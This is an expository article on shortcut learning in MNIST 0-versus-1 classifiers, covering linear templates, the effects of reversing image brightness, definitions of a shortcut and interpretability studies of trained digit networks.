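# Shortcut solutions in MNIST classifiers: when "1" is learned as a reversed "0"

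## Digit classifiers and what counts as a shortcut

A digit classifier is a program that takes an image of a handwritten digit and returns a label from 0 to 9. Researchers have trained and compared such programs for decades, mostly on a collection of images called MNIST, and the best now make fewer than one mistake per thousand images. Accuracy alone doesn't show how a program chooses its labels. In the smallest version of the task, every image is a 0 or a 1. A program that sorts these without error may rely on little more than the brightness in the middle of the image, where a 0 has a hole and a 1 has a stroke. Such a program has no description of a 1 as an upright line, and it would also label a 0 with reversed brightness as a 1, because the hole would be bright.

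In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that does well on test data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work. The intended rule is the one the task's designers had in mind, which for digits is to recognise each one by the shape of its strokes.

### The MNIST images

*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They took the digits from two older collections of the US standards institute NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students, and made sure that no writer appears in both the training and the test images. They resized each pure black-and-white original to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels, keeping its proportions, which left some grey along the edges of the strokes. They then placed each digit's centre of mass, the average position of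 its ink, at the middle of a 28 × 28 field.

Each MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink). The official page describes the digits as black ink on white, but most software shows high values as bright, so the digits usually appear as bright strokes on a dark background. Dividing by 255 gives pixel values between 0 and 1.

This preprocessing makes the digits easier to classify, but it also creates regularities that have little to do with reading. Centring matters most for 0 and 1. Centring by mass puts the hole of a typical 0 and the stroke of a typical 1 on the same few pixels, because a ring's centre of mass lies in its hole and a straight stroke's lies on the stroke. Without centring, the hole and the stroke would vary in position, and no fixed group of pixels would be so informative.

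The all-zero margin around the digits is just as predictable, and *Incorporating Inductive Biases to Energy-based Generative Models* (2025) treats it as prior knowledge worth building into a model.

*Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) found that, in a sample of 500 images per digit, more than half of all pixels were exactly 0 and the average value was about 34 out of 255. A classifier trained on MNIST therefore learns only from images that are mostly black.

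A classifier's test scores can depend on regularities too small for a human reader to see. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed MNIST's lost processing steps and found a rounding error in the final centring, which leaves the average centre of mass half a pixel from the true middle. Training on correctly centred images gave substantially worse results on the standard test images.

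With regularities like these, 0 and 1 can be distinguished in many ways. *Machine learning with sub-diffraction resolution in the photon-counting regime* (2024) plotted how far the ink of 300 digits spreads from the centre and found the two classes well separated by that measure alone. *A new approach in machine learning* (2014) used only five small logic gates to tell them apart with very high probability. The most complete result is in Hajnal's *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026), which shows that one weighted sum of pixels, compared with one threshold, can separate all 6,903 zeros from all 7,877 ones in the combined training and test sets. Hajnal's method establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that the middle pixels alone would be enough.

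The result also does not extend to all ten digits. No single weighted sum can fully separate seven of the digit pairs, including 3 and 5 or 4 and 9, or separate any one digit from the other nine. Telling 0 from 1 is unusually easy, and a rule that works for those two digits may fail once 2 is added.

### From pixels to probabilities

The simplest classifier gives each class $k$ a score

$$z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k,$$

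where $x$ is the list of pixel values, $w_k$ holds one weight per pixel and $b_k$ is a constant. The weights form a template: laid out as a 28 × 28 picture, they show where ink raises the score and where it lowers it. The score $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) inserts layers of units between the pixels and the logits. Every unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below and passes the result on if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. With one such layer,

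$$h = \max(0,\, W_1x + b_1), \qquad z = W_2h + b_2.$$

Each row of $W_1$ is again a template with its weights tied to particular pixels.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) instead slides a small grid of weights $K$, a filter, across the image:

$$h(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\, \sum_{u,v} K(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v) + b\Big).$$

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same filter at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge will respond to it anywhere in the image. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones, and a final weighted sum produces the logits. A residual network (ResNet) is a CNN built from blocks that add their input to their output, $h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$, where $F_l$ is a short stack of filter layers. Each block only has to compute a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

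In all three designs the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two classes this reduces to $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_0)})$, so the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. A network can make "1" more probable by finding evidence for a 1 or against a 0. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on the training images, and nothing in the procedure refers to strokes.

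Accuracy is the share of images for which the class with the largest logit matches the label. LeCun and colleagues list error rates, the complement of accuracy, of 12.0% for a plain linear classifier on all ten digits, 4.7% for an MLP with 300 hidden units and 0.95% for LeNet-5, an early CNN. The best published accuracy that Hajnal cites is 99.91%, from an ensemble of CNNs. Yadav and Bottou calculate that an error rate of 1% measured on 10,000 images is uncertain by 0.2 percentage points either way. Their version of LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.82% on the standard test images and 1.08% on 50,000 further test digits that they recovered from the same source.

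### Four kinds of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sorts decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. The next contains the rules that fit the training data, and the third contains those that also succeed on an ordinary test set, meaning held-out images from the same distribution as the training images. The innermost set contains the intended rule, which also works on a shifted test set, where the images have been changed so that a shortcut fails. For example, each image $x$ can be replaced by its negative, $1 - x$, which swaps bright and dark.

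Simplified rules for telling 0 from 1 show where the boundaries fall:

| Rule | Training images | Ordinary test set | Negative images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything "1" | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise the training images and label anything else "1" | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Label an image "1" if its middle is bright | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Go by the shape of the strokes | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

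By Hajnal's counts of the test digits, labelling everything "1" would be right about 54% of the time, and the memorising rule would do no better on new images. The bright-middle rule stands in for the weighted sums a real classifier would use. This rule is a shortcut because it succeeds on the ordinary test set but fails on the negatives. Accuracy on the ordinary test set cannot distinguish it from a rule about strokes. Geirhos and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in an MLP that sorted stars from moons by their location.

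### Who decides which rule is intended

Anyone can check whether a rule fits the training images or succeeds on held-out ones, but identifying the intended rule requires asking people. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the answer is "in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have clear expectations. *Shortcuts*, an essay for general readers in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, points out that location and shape both solved the star and moon task as the network received it, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

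The objection is stronger when the only classes are 0 and 1. Every image that is not a 0 is then a 1, so "not a 0" correctly defines "1" on that task. A critic who calls this definition a shortcut is judging the classifier on a wider task, with other digits or other kinds of image, that the labels did not specify.

Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation "spurious", the usual word for one that a model ought not to use. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined the reasons given in 287 papers. Failure on new data was a reason in 44% of them, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harm in 28% and difference from human judgement in 18%, with some papers counted more than once. Only 4% relied on the statistical meaning, a correlation without a causal link.

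Whether the bright-middle rule counts as a shortcut depends on the criterion. People would probably describe a 1 by its line, so the rule is unlike human judgement. It fails on new data if the new data include negatives, and may not fail otherwise. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely name the new data they have in mind, and that if every conceivable distribution counted, every correlation would be spurious. It is harder to call the rule irrelevant, because the ink in the middle of a 1 is part of the digit, whereas the grass behind a cow is only background. Under the causal test, the rule might not be a shortcut at all, since the writer put ink there in order to write a 1.

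Formal definitions of a shortcut differ in how they decide which features are relevant. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) starts from a list of features relevant to the task and calls a model's reliance on any other correlated feature a shortcut. In its example, water in the background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird and relevant if the task is to classify the habitat. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) tries to use probabilities instead. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part gives, but it adds none once the model is in use. Under this definition, the bright middle is not a shortcut for clean digits, because stroke shape already settles whether an image is a 0 or a 1 and no other feature can add information,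 even in training.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, offer a more elaborate definition. For them a feature is a property that takes exactly as many values as there are classes. A core feature agrees with the labels on every pair of images in a chosen sample space: two images share its value exactly when they share a label. A shortcut feature exists only by comparison with another feature and for a particular classifier $f$. To compare $A$ with $B$, Li and colleagues collect the pairs of images that differ in $A$ and agree in $B$, and compute over them the average

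$$S_A = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(f(X_i), f(X_j)) - \delta(Y(X_i), Y(X_j))\big],$$

where $Y$ gives the true label and $\delta$ is 1 if its two entries are equal and 0 if they are not. $S_B$ is the same average over pairs that differ in $B$ and agree in $A$. If $S_A < S_B$, then $A$ is a shortcut relative to $B$, and $(S_B - S_A)/2$ measures the bias.

A simple example uses four images: a 0, a 1 and the negative of each, with true labels that follow stroke shape. Let $A$ be the brightness of the middle and $B$ the shape, and suppose the classifier labels images by $A$. Each digit and its negative differ in $A$ and agree in $B$. Their true labels match, but the classifier gives them different labels, so $S_A = 0 - 1 = -1$. The 0 and the negative 1 are both dark in the middle, and the 1 and the negative 0 are both bright there. The true labels differ within each of these pairs, but the classifier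 gives both images the same label, so $S_B = 1 - 0 = 1$. The bias is 1, the maximum. If the classifier used shape instead, both averages would be 0 and it would have no bias.

Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature. They also prove that, where a core feature exists, any classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it. The proof of the second theorem uses the classifier's own outputs as the shortcut feature, so the result covers mistakes caused by overfitting as well as those caused by a bright middle. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of mistake.

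The definition also depends heavily on the sample space. If the two negatives are removed from the example, brightness and shape agree on the one remaining pair. Both averages then run over no pairs, so neither feature can be a shortcut relative to the other. The bright middle also qualifies as a core feature, because it matches the labels perfectly. The same is true of Hajnal's weighted sum on all of MNIST's 0s and 1s. To show that either rule is a shortcut, someone must first add images on which it disagrees with stroke shape, and decide that a dark line on a bright background is still a 1.

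## How "1" can be learned as "0" with its brightness reversed

A classifier trained only on 0s and 1s needs a single number for each image that measures how strongly the evidence favours "1" over "0". It can compute that number without a separate description of either digit. When the number is a weighted sum of pixel values, simple algebra gives its value for the negative of any image.

### One score for two classes

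Let the score be the difference between the logits, the only thing that two-class softmax depends on:

$$s(x) = z_1(x) - z_0(x).$$

The classifier labels an image "1" when the score is positive. In every architecture that ends in a two-class softmax, evidence for a 1 counts the same as evidence against a 0.

The weights of a linear classifier show the same symmetry. *Softmax regression*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, shows that each training image $x$ changes the template (weight vector) of class $k$ by a multiple of $(y_k - p_k)\,x$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. With two classes, the errors $y_k - p_k$ are equal and opposite, so each update subtracts from one template what it adds to the other. If both templates start at zero, the template for "1" remains the exact negative of the template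 for "0" throughout training. If they start at random values, their sum stays constant and doesn't affect the predictions, which depend on the templates only through their difference.

A deeper network has this symmetry only in its last layer, which weighs hidden units instead of pixels. One of those units might respond to closed loops or to upright lines. With only two classes, the network doesn't need a separate description of each digit, but it can still learn a good description.

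### A worked example on nine pixels

Take a 3 × 3 image in which 1 means bright and 0 means dark. Let the digit 0 be the eight border pixels and the digit 1 be the middle column. Subtracting the first image from the second gives a template:

$$x_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad x_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad w=x_1-x_0=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&-1\\-1&1&-1\\-1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

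The centre gets a weight of +1 because it is bright only in the 1. The pixels above and below it get 0 because they are bright in both digits, and the other six get −1 because they are bright only in the 0. If the weights start at zero, the first training update moves them in exactly this direction. Both images start with a probability of one half, so the update adds half a copy of the 1 and subtracts half a copy of the 0.

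On these weights alone the 0 scores −6 and the 1 scores +1. A bias of 2.5 puts the threshold midway between them.

| Image | Bright pixels | Score, difference weights | Score, after long training | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | eight border pixels | −3.5 | −3.5 | "0" |
| 1 | middle column | +3.5 | +3.5 | "1" |
| Negative of the 0 | centre only | +3.5 | +2.2 | "1" |
| Negative of the 1 | left and right columns | −3.5 | −4.8 | "0" |
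| Blank | none | +2.5 | +0.6 | "1" |

With the difference weights, the classifier gives both the real 1 and a single dot in the middle a 0.97 probability of being a 1. The real 1 scores 3.5 points, of which 2.5 come from the bias and 1 from the centre pixel, while the two ends of the stroke contribute nothing. The classifier identifies a 1 mostly by the absence of a ring, so a blank image keeps the 2.5 points and gets the label "1" with a probability of 0.92.

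The fourth column of the table gives scores from weights learned by gradient training, to check that these labels don't depend on weights picked by hand. Training starts from zero, with the bias learning at the same rate as the weights, and soon lowers the 0's score well below the threshold. The 1's score rises above the threshold more slowly, so later updates add more of the 1's image to the weights than they subtract of the 0's. The weights approach the proportions 12 at the centre, 5 above and below it and −7 elsewhere, with a bias of 5. The scores are rescaled so that the two training images again score −3.5 and +3.5. The ends of the stroke now count in favour of a 1, but the dot and the blank image still get the label "1".

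No study seems to document exactly this rule in a network trained on 0s and 1s, so the case here is derived rather than observed. The closest documented examples are a Boolean circuit in *Reverse Derivative Ascent* (2021) and a labelling rule that compares images with a 1 and with an inverted "anti-1", which *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* uncovered.

The circuit treats each of the 784 pixels as on or off and learns a mask of on and off pixels. It counts the pixels that are on in both the input and the mask, and outputs "1" if that count is less than a quarter of the number of on pixels in the mask. The researchers designed it so that the mask should come to resemble an average 0, and it reached 99.2% accuracy on the two digits. The circuit has no mask for a 1, so it must also label a blank image and the exact negative of the mask "1", since neither overlaps the mask.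 The researchers consider comparison with an average 0 reasonable for two such different digits, but they expect it to generalise poorly.

### What reversal does to a linear score

For any linear score $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, reversing the image turns $w\cdot x$ into $\sum_i w_i - w\cdot x$. It follows that

$$s(1-x) = C - s(x), \qquad C = \sum_i w_i + 2b.$$

When $C$ is zero, reversing an image's brightness changes the sign of its score but not the size. In the example, $C$ is zero because the difference weights sum to −5 and twice the bias is 5. After long training, $C$ is about −1.3, so the brightness-reversed 0 scores 2.2 instead of 3.5.

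When $C$ is nonzero, images of at most one digit can keep their label under reversal. If $C < 0$, a correctly labelled 1 has a positive score, so its reversed image scores below zero and is labelled "0". A correctly labelled 0 keeps its label only if its score lies between $C$ and zero. If $C > 0$, the reversed image of every correctly labelled 0 is labelled "1". So if the intended label depends on the shape of the stroke and not its brightness, a linear classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary 0s and 1s must mislabel every reversed image of at least one digit.

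This applies to the weighted sum that Hajnal showed can separate all of MNIST's 0s and 1s, and also to an ordinary student exercise. In Ben-Gurion University's *Homework on Linear and Logistic Regressions* (2021), students train a single template on MNIST's 0s and 1s and are told to expect 100% accuracy on both the training and test images. No choice of weights could have given that template the same accuracy on negatives.

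Real digits vary, so a template has to work with class averages. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the average 0 and the average 1, let $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, and put the threshold midway between the scores of the two averages. Then

$$C = w\cdot(1-\mu_0-\mu_1).$$

This is zero when the two averages add up to 1 at every pixel with a nonzero weight, so that each average is the other with its brightness reversed at those pixels. It can also be zero when departures from this pattern at different pixels cancel. On the 3 × 3 grid, the ends of the stroke don't fit this pattern because they are bright in both digits, but they have no effect because their weight is 0.

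In MNIST, the average "1" is not the average "0" with its brightness reversed. *Exploring handwritten digit classification*, a 2018 post on the blog Variance Explained, averaged the first 10,000 training images by digit and measured how far each image was from its digit's average. The 1s were closest to their average, while the 0s and 2s were the most spread out. The post also found that most pixels are fully on or fully off, with few grey values in between.

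For pixels that are only ever on or off, those distances determine the sign of $C$. Each pixel contributes

$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)(1-\mu_0-\mu_1) = \mu_1(1-\mu_1) - \mu_0(1-\mu_0),$$

and $\mu(1-\mu)$ is the variance of a pixel that is on in a share $\mu$ of the images. Summed over the image, $C$ is the total variance of the 1s minus the total variance of the 0s. Since the 0s vary more, $C$ should be negative for MNIST. Reversed 1s should then all turn into "0", while reversed 0s turn into "1" only if their original scores were low enough.

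A change to the small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of the six outer pixels with a weight of −1 is now bright in only half of the 0s, independently of the others. The weights there shrink to −0.5 and the midway bias to 0.25. The average 0 now scores −1.25 and the 1 scores +1.25, but $C$ is −1.5. The negative of the 1 scores −2.75 and is still labeled "0". The negatives of the 0s score −0.25 on average, which also gives the label "0". Only 0s with at least four of the six pixels bright, about a third of them, are labeled "1" when reversed. Half is an exaggeration for real handwriting, but the effect is in the same direction. A template like this may label most negatives "0".

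Digits also vary in position. LeCun notes in *MNIST handwritten digit database* that some template-based methods make fewer errors when digits are centred by bounding box than when they are centred by centre of mass, as in MNIST.

In a trained network, the weights on the margin pixels can also affect the result. Each update is a multiple of the image, so the weight of a pixel that is dark in every training image keeps its starting value. These weights have no effect while the margin is dark, but the negative of a digit lights up the whole margin. A 20 × 20 box around the digit leaves 384 of the 784 pixels outside it. If their starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1, enough to move a borderline image across the threshold in either direction. Starting these weights at zero avoids the problem,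 and a penalty on large weights shrinks it. Without either, two networks with identical accuracy on ordinary digits can classify the same negative differently because of their random starting weights.

### How few pixels are enough

Variance Explained suggested that a few pixels at the centre, or at the left and right edges of the 0, would make a very good classifier for 0 and 1. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) extended this by fitting a separate logistic regression to every pixel for every pair of digits. It kept the pixel with the best training accuracy for each pair and tested it on held-out images. One pixel separated 0 from 1 with an accuracy of 0.99, the best result of the 45 pairs. The worst was 0.76, for 3 and 5, and only 15 pairs reached 0.9.

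The other 783 pixels can therefore add about one percentage point for 0 and 1. A single-pixel rule also avoids the complications of averages and margins. If the pixel is fully bright or fully dark, reversing the image moves it across the threshold, wherever the threshold lies. Ignoring images where that pixel is grey, a rule that is right on 99% of ordinary digits must then be right on about 1% of their negatives.

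Chicchi, Buffoni and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Input Feature Relevance via Spectral Neural Networks*, obtained a similar result from a network with three hidden layers. They rewrote each weight leaving pixel $i$ as

$$w_{ji} = \lambda_i\,\psi_{ji},$$

so that a single factor $\lambda_i$ scales everything the pixel sends to the first hidden layer. A penalty during training pushed the factors of unhelpful pixels towards zero, and the researchers ranked the pixels by the size of what remained. Trained on 0s and 1s alone, the network was more than 99% accurate. With only the 20 highest-ranked pixels it did nearly as well as with all 784.

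The 20 pixels form a pattern much like the 3 × 3 template. Images of a 1 activate a cluster in the centre, and images of a 0 activate a complementary set around it. For 5 and 9, Chicchi and colleagues found that 14 pixels gave about 90%. Most of these pixels are in the upper right, where a 9 has a closed loop and a 5 does not.

The experiment shows that a small set of pixels is enough to classify the digits, and that the set it found is split between the middle and the area around it. The short list of 20 pixels depended on the penalty and on 5,000 passes through the training data. With far fewer passes, the network still classified accurately, but the relevant pixels spread across nearly the whole image, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks use only 20 pixels.

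Another small set comes from an experiment that used simulated soft robots as classifiers instead of a neural network. *Morphological Cognition* (Mertan and Cheney, 2025) describes how the robots were evolved out of small blocks. Some blocks expand and contract in a steady rhythm to drive the robot, and others each grow or shrink with the brightness of one pixel in a 14 × 14 image. Evolution favoured robots that moved one way for a 0 and the other way for a 1. One robot did this with six sensor blocks, and another used a horizontal strip across the image.

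Each robot evolved with a single image of a 0 and a single image of a 1, so the result shows that six sensors were enough for those two images, not for the digits in general. Mertan and Cheney tested how well such robots generalise by showing ten randomly chosen ones 1,000 held-out images. The average accuracy was 76.57%, and seven of the ten exceeded 80%. Some scored below 50% because the scoring counted an image as a mistake whenever the robot moved less than three block lengths, even in the right direction. On average, the ten did about as well as a one-layer MLP with 17 hidden units trained on the same two images.

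Before that test, the researchers had removed robots that produced the right movement by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator. This was also a shortcut, but it relied on the simulated physics rather than the digits.

### An opposite template does not invert the image

"The classifier has learned that a 1 is a reversed 0" can describe two different mechanisms. In the linear case the description fits the outputs, because a template with its signs changed satisfies

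$$-w_0\cdot x = w_0\cdot(1-x) - \sum_i (w_0)_i.$$

The opposite template has the same weights as the original with their signs reversed. Applying it to an image gives the same score, apart from a constant, as applying the original template to the image's negative. The classifier computes this score by multiplying the original pixels by the reversed weights and adding the results, without ever producing the negative.

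A network with hidden layers could actually invert the image. A hidden unit with a weight of −1 on one pixel and a bias of 1 outputs $1 - x_i$, so a layer of 784 such units, one per pixel, would compute the complete negative. Later layers could then detect whether the negative contains a ring.

On the 3 × 3 grid, the two mechanisms disagree about simple images. The opposite template labels a blank image "1". An inverting network would turn the blank image into a solid bright square, find no hole in it, and reject it as a "1". It would also reject the 1 it was trained on, because the negative of that image is two separate columns with gaps between them at the top and bottom. Training on these images rewards measuring how much an image overlaps a ring, which is different from detecting whether it is a ring.

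A network using either mechanism labels the negative of a 0 as "1", so that result alone cannot distinguish the two. Testing the network on blank images and broken rings, or inspecting its hidden units directly, is a better way to tell them apart.

### Ruling out nine other digits

With ten classes there is no longer a single difference to learn. The probability of "1" is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq 1} e^{z_j-z_1}},$$

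which is high only if $z_1$ exceeds all nine rivals. The Edinburgh notes point out that a large weight at some pixel need not favour a class, because another class may have a larger weight there. An exact opposite of the 0 template is no longer enough either, since a 7 or a 4 also differs from a 0.

A class can still win by elimination. Add a 7 to the 3 × 3 grid, made of the top row and the right column. Let $a$ be the brightness of the middle-left pixel and $c$ that of the top-right one, and set

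$$z_0 = 10a - 5, \qquad z_7 = 10(c-a) - 5, \qquad z_1 = 0.$$

Both pixels are bright in the 0, only the top-right one is bright in the 7, and neither is bright in the 1. The classifier labels all three correctly, each with a probability of about 0.99, although its logit for "1" is the same for every image. It also labels a blank image and the negative of the 0 as "1", with the same probability as a real 1.

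The constant logit for "1" is less unusual than it seems, because any linear ten-class classifier can be rewritten to give "1" no weights. Subtracting the template for "1" from all ten templates, and its bias from all ten biases, does this without changing any prediction. Whether "1" has its own template is therefore partly a matter of convention, but the classifier's answers to images outside the ten classes are the same either way.

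More classes put more constraints on the weights. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, searched for sets of pixels that together strongly influence an MLP's output. For images of 0s and 8s alone, the important pixels were those of the 8's inner bar. For 1s and 7s, they were those of the 7's top bar and those that reflect its width and angle. For all ten digits, they traced the general boundary of each digit. Reing and colleagues' explanation is that features such as the 7's top bar also occur in other digits. They describe only one set of pretrained weights, so the change seems to come from the choice of images and not from retraining. Two standard attribution methods, which rate pixels by their influence on the output, gave roughly similar results for two digits and for ten.

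A classifier trained on all ten digits can still learn 0 and 1 as near opposites. *Looking inside neural nets*, a chapter of ml4a's online course, displays the ten templates of a linear MNIST classifier. They look like blurred digits, and the one for 0 has a dark centre because the other digits usually have ink there. In a second network, with ten hidden units, the 0 class relies more on units with strong weights around the rim, while the 1 class, which the chapter calls "almost the opposite", relies more on units with strong weights in the middle. This description comes from inspecting one network by eye. In the chapter's examples of confident mistakes, other digits that contain thin lines tend to be labelled 1, which suggests that thin lines also count as positive evidence for a 1.

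## What has been found inside trained digit networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled file. Digit networks are small enough to be good for practicing this. The closest thing anyone has found to a brightness-reversed digit inside one came from a puzzle.

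### A CNN trained on secret labels

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posed the puzzle in February 2023 and reviewed the outcome in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Casper invented a rule that divides MNIST images into two roughly equal classes, trained a small CNN on the resulting labels, and published the network without the rule. The network has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 200 units and two outputs. It matches the secret labels on 95.58% of test images. Casper's hints included this figure, the fact that the rule could be described in one sentence, and a picture of one handwritten 1.

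Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle within a few months. Casper numbered the classes 1 and 0, which are easy to confuse with the digits. The solution shows why "outer" and "middle" are better names.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked backwards from the output. In this network, the difference between the two logits is a weighted sum of the activity of the 200 units. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which this activity varied most, then plotted each image along them. The two directions captured about 90% of the variation, and the images fell along two lines that met in a V. Images in the middle class were near the corner, and images in the outer class were along the arms. The network had separated two kinds of outer image, even though the labels did not distinguish between them.

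The next step was feature visualisation, which computes an image that activates a chosen unit or direction as strongly as possible. It showed nothing clear for the arms of the V. For the 200 individual units, it mostly produced either an upright stroke or the same stroke with its sign reversed. Units with the upright stroke drove one arm, and units with the reversed stroke drove the other.

The 1 from Casper's hint was the image farthest along the first arm. The image farthest along the second arm was a handwritten 0, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn regarded as a dead end. They then fed the network the negative of the hinted 1, and this negative image fell in the direction of the second arm.

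Trial and error gave them a formula. Let $c$ be the hinted 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and give each image the score

$$r(x) = \sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac12\right).$$

A bright pixel adds as much as half a point to an image's score where the hinted 1 has ink and subtracts half a point where it has none. Images scoring between −67.9 and −30.4 belong to the middle class, and the rest to the outer class. The published thresholds are 255 times larger because they use pixel values up to 255. Of the 60,000 training images, about 17,000 score above this range, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. The counts show that the images above and below the range form class 1, so the written summary of the solution is mistaken in assigning all three groups to class 0.

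This formula gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of images. The network mislabels more than 4% of test images, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not expect any simple rule to fit it much better.

Casper's actual rule used the L1 distance from the hinted 1, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1 and images at a medium distance got 0. The two rules nearly coincide. Wherever a pixel is fully dark or fully bright in at least one of the two images,

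$$|x_i - c_i| = c_i - 2x_i\left(c_i-\tfrac12\right),$$

so the total distance is $\sum_i c_i - 2r(x)$, and sorting images by distance is the same as sorting them by score in reverse. The rules can only disagree because of pixels that are grey in both images.

The "anti-1" follows from the same algebra. At those pixels, an image's distance to the hinted 1 and its distance to the negative of that 1 always add up to 1. An image far from the hinted 1 is therefore close to the negative, so a rule that selects distant images selects ones that resemble the negative, even though the negative isn't part of the rule.

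MNIST contains only 7,877 ones, however, so more than half of the 17,000 images above the band must be other digits. A blank image scores 0, which also puts it above the band, on the same side as the hinted 1. For most digits, the score largely measures how much ink falls outside one narrow stroke, so an image can count as "1-like" simply because it has little ink there.

### Testing the explanation by intervention

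The plot and pictures suggest that the network computes its answer in the way described, but they do not establish it. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn divided the 200 units into 48 that detect similarity to the hinted 1, 31 that detect similarity to its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. They tested this division by ablation, replacing the activity of chosen units to see what the network does without them.

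Disabling the units by setting them to zero gave misleading results. The anti-1 detectors normally contribute a negative amount when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero made the network assign almost every image to the outer class. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore set each unit to the lowest value it took on any image in the dataset. Disabling the anti-1 detectors this way reduced accuracy to chance on images resembling the anti-1 but barely changed it on images resembling the 1. Disabling the 1 detectors had the opposite effect.

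Casper found a further test, causal scrubbing, the most compelling. It replaces a unit's activity with its activity on another image whenever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. An unused unit can take its value from any image. A detector that should be silent can take its value from any image on which it should be silent, and one that should be active can take its value from an image with a similar score. With all these swaps made at once, 93 to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, as long as the scores of the matched images differed by no more than about 1%. The explanation therefore covers most of what the network does, but it leaves out something that affects the other 6 to 7% of labels.

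Every unit that matters in this network raises the logit of an outer class. No unit detects the middle class, so the network predicts it when neither group of detectors responds strongly enough. The worked example with a constant logit for "1" had the same structure, but here it arose through gradient training.

The network learned a template and its opposite because Casper's labels rewarded exactly that. A network that recognised 1s by their shape would have done worse, since most of the outer class are not 1s. The learned rule matched the intended rule to within a few per cent, so the case cannot show a network taking a shortcut. It does show that a CNN can represent one digit image and its negative with separate groups of units, and that careful analysis can find those groups.

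The result is also weaker evidence that inspection can discover rules than it might seem. Casper later regretted giving the picture as a hint, because one person used it to work out the labels by testing images on the network, without looking inside. He was confident, though, that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

### Whole-digit templates in fully connected networks

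Networks trained on the ordinary ten labels have been harder to explain. In *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), Olah, Carter and colleagues described an attempt at the AI company Anthropic to analyse MLPs with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 units each. They knew of no account of how even networks this small classify MNIST. The pixel weights can be read directly when there is no hidden layer, but adding a single hidden layer made the units look inscrutable.

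They used dictionary learning, which describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Each direction, or feature, is meant to represent something simpler than a single unit does. A network with 64 units may represent many more than 64 features if only a few are present at once, which is called superposition.

The features that Olah and colleagues found often corresponded to whole digits. A digit usually had several features, one for each way of writing it, and each raised the probability of that digit in the output. The researchers suggested that the networks match images against templates. A classifier without a hidden layer has to fit every style of a digit with one template, so having several would be a natural improvement. The researchers found no features for edges, lines or loops, which they had considered as possible parts from which a network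 could assemble a digit.

A network that has learned a template of a whole 1 has learned more than the absence of a 0, but less than a description of a stroke, because the template's weights are tied to particular pixels.

The researchers doubted whether the features were real components of the networks or just clusters of similar images. Dictionary learning finds features in the activity that a set of images produces, and images of the same digit in the same style would form clusters in almost any representation. The researchers found no number of features beyond which adding more stopped helping much, which would have been one sign of a true set. Accurate reconstruction required either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once. They asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

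Later work on other networks has not removed this doubt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the features found by dictionary learning are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, so they leave the mechanism underdetermined. Two lists of features, one containing whole digits and the other containing parts of digits, could describe the same activity equally well.

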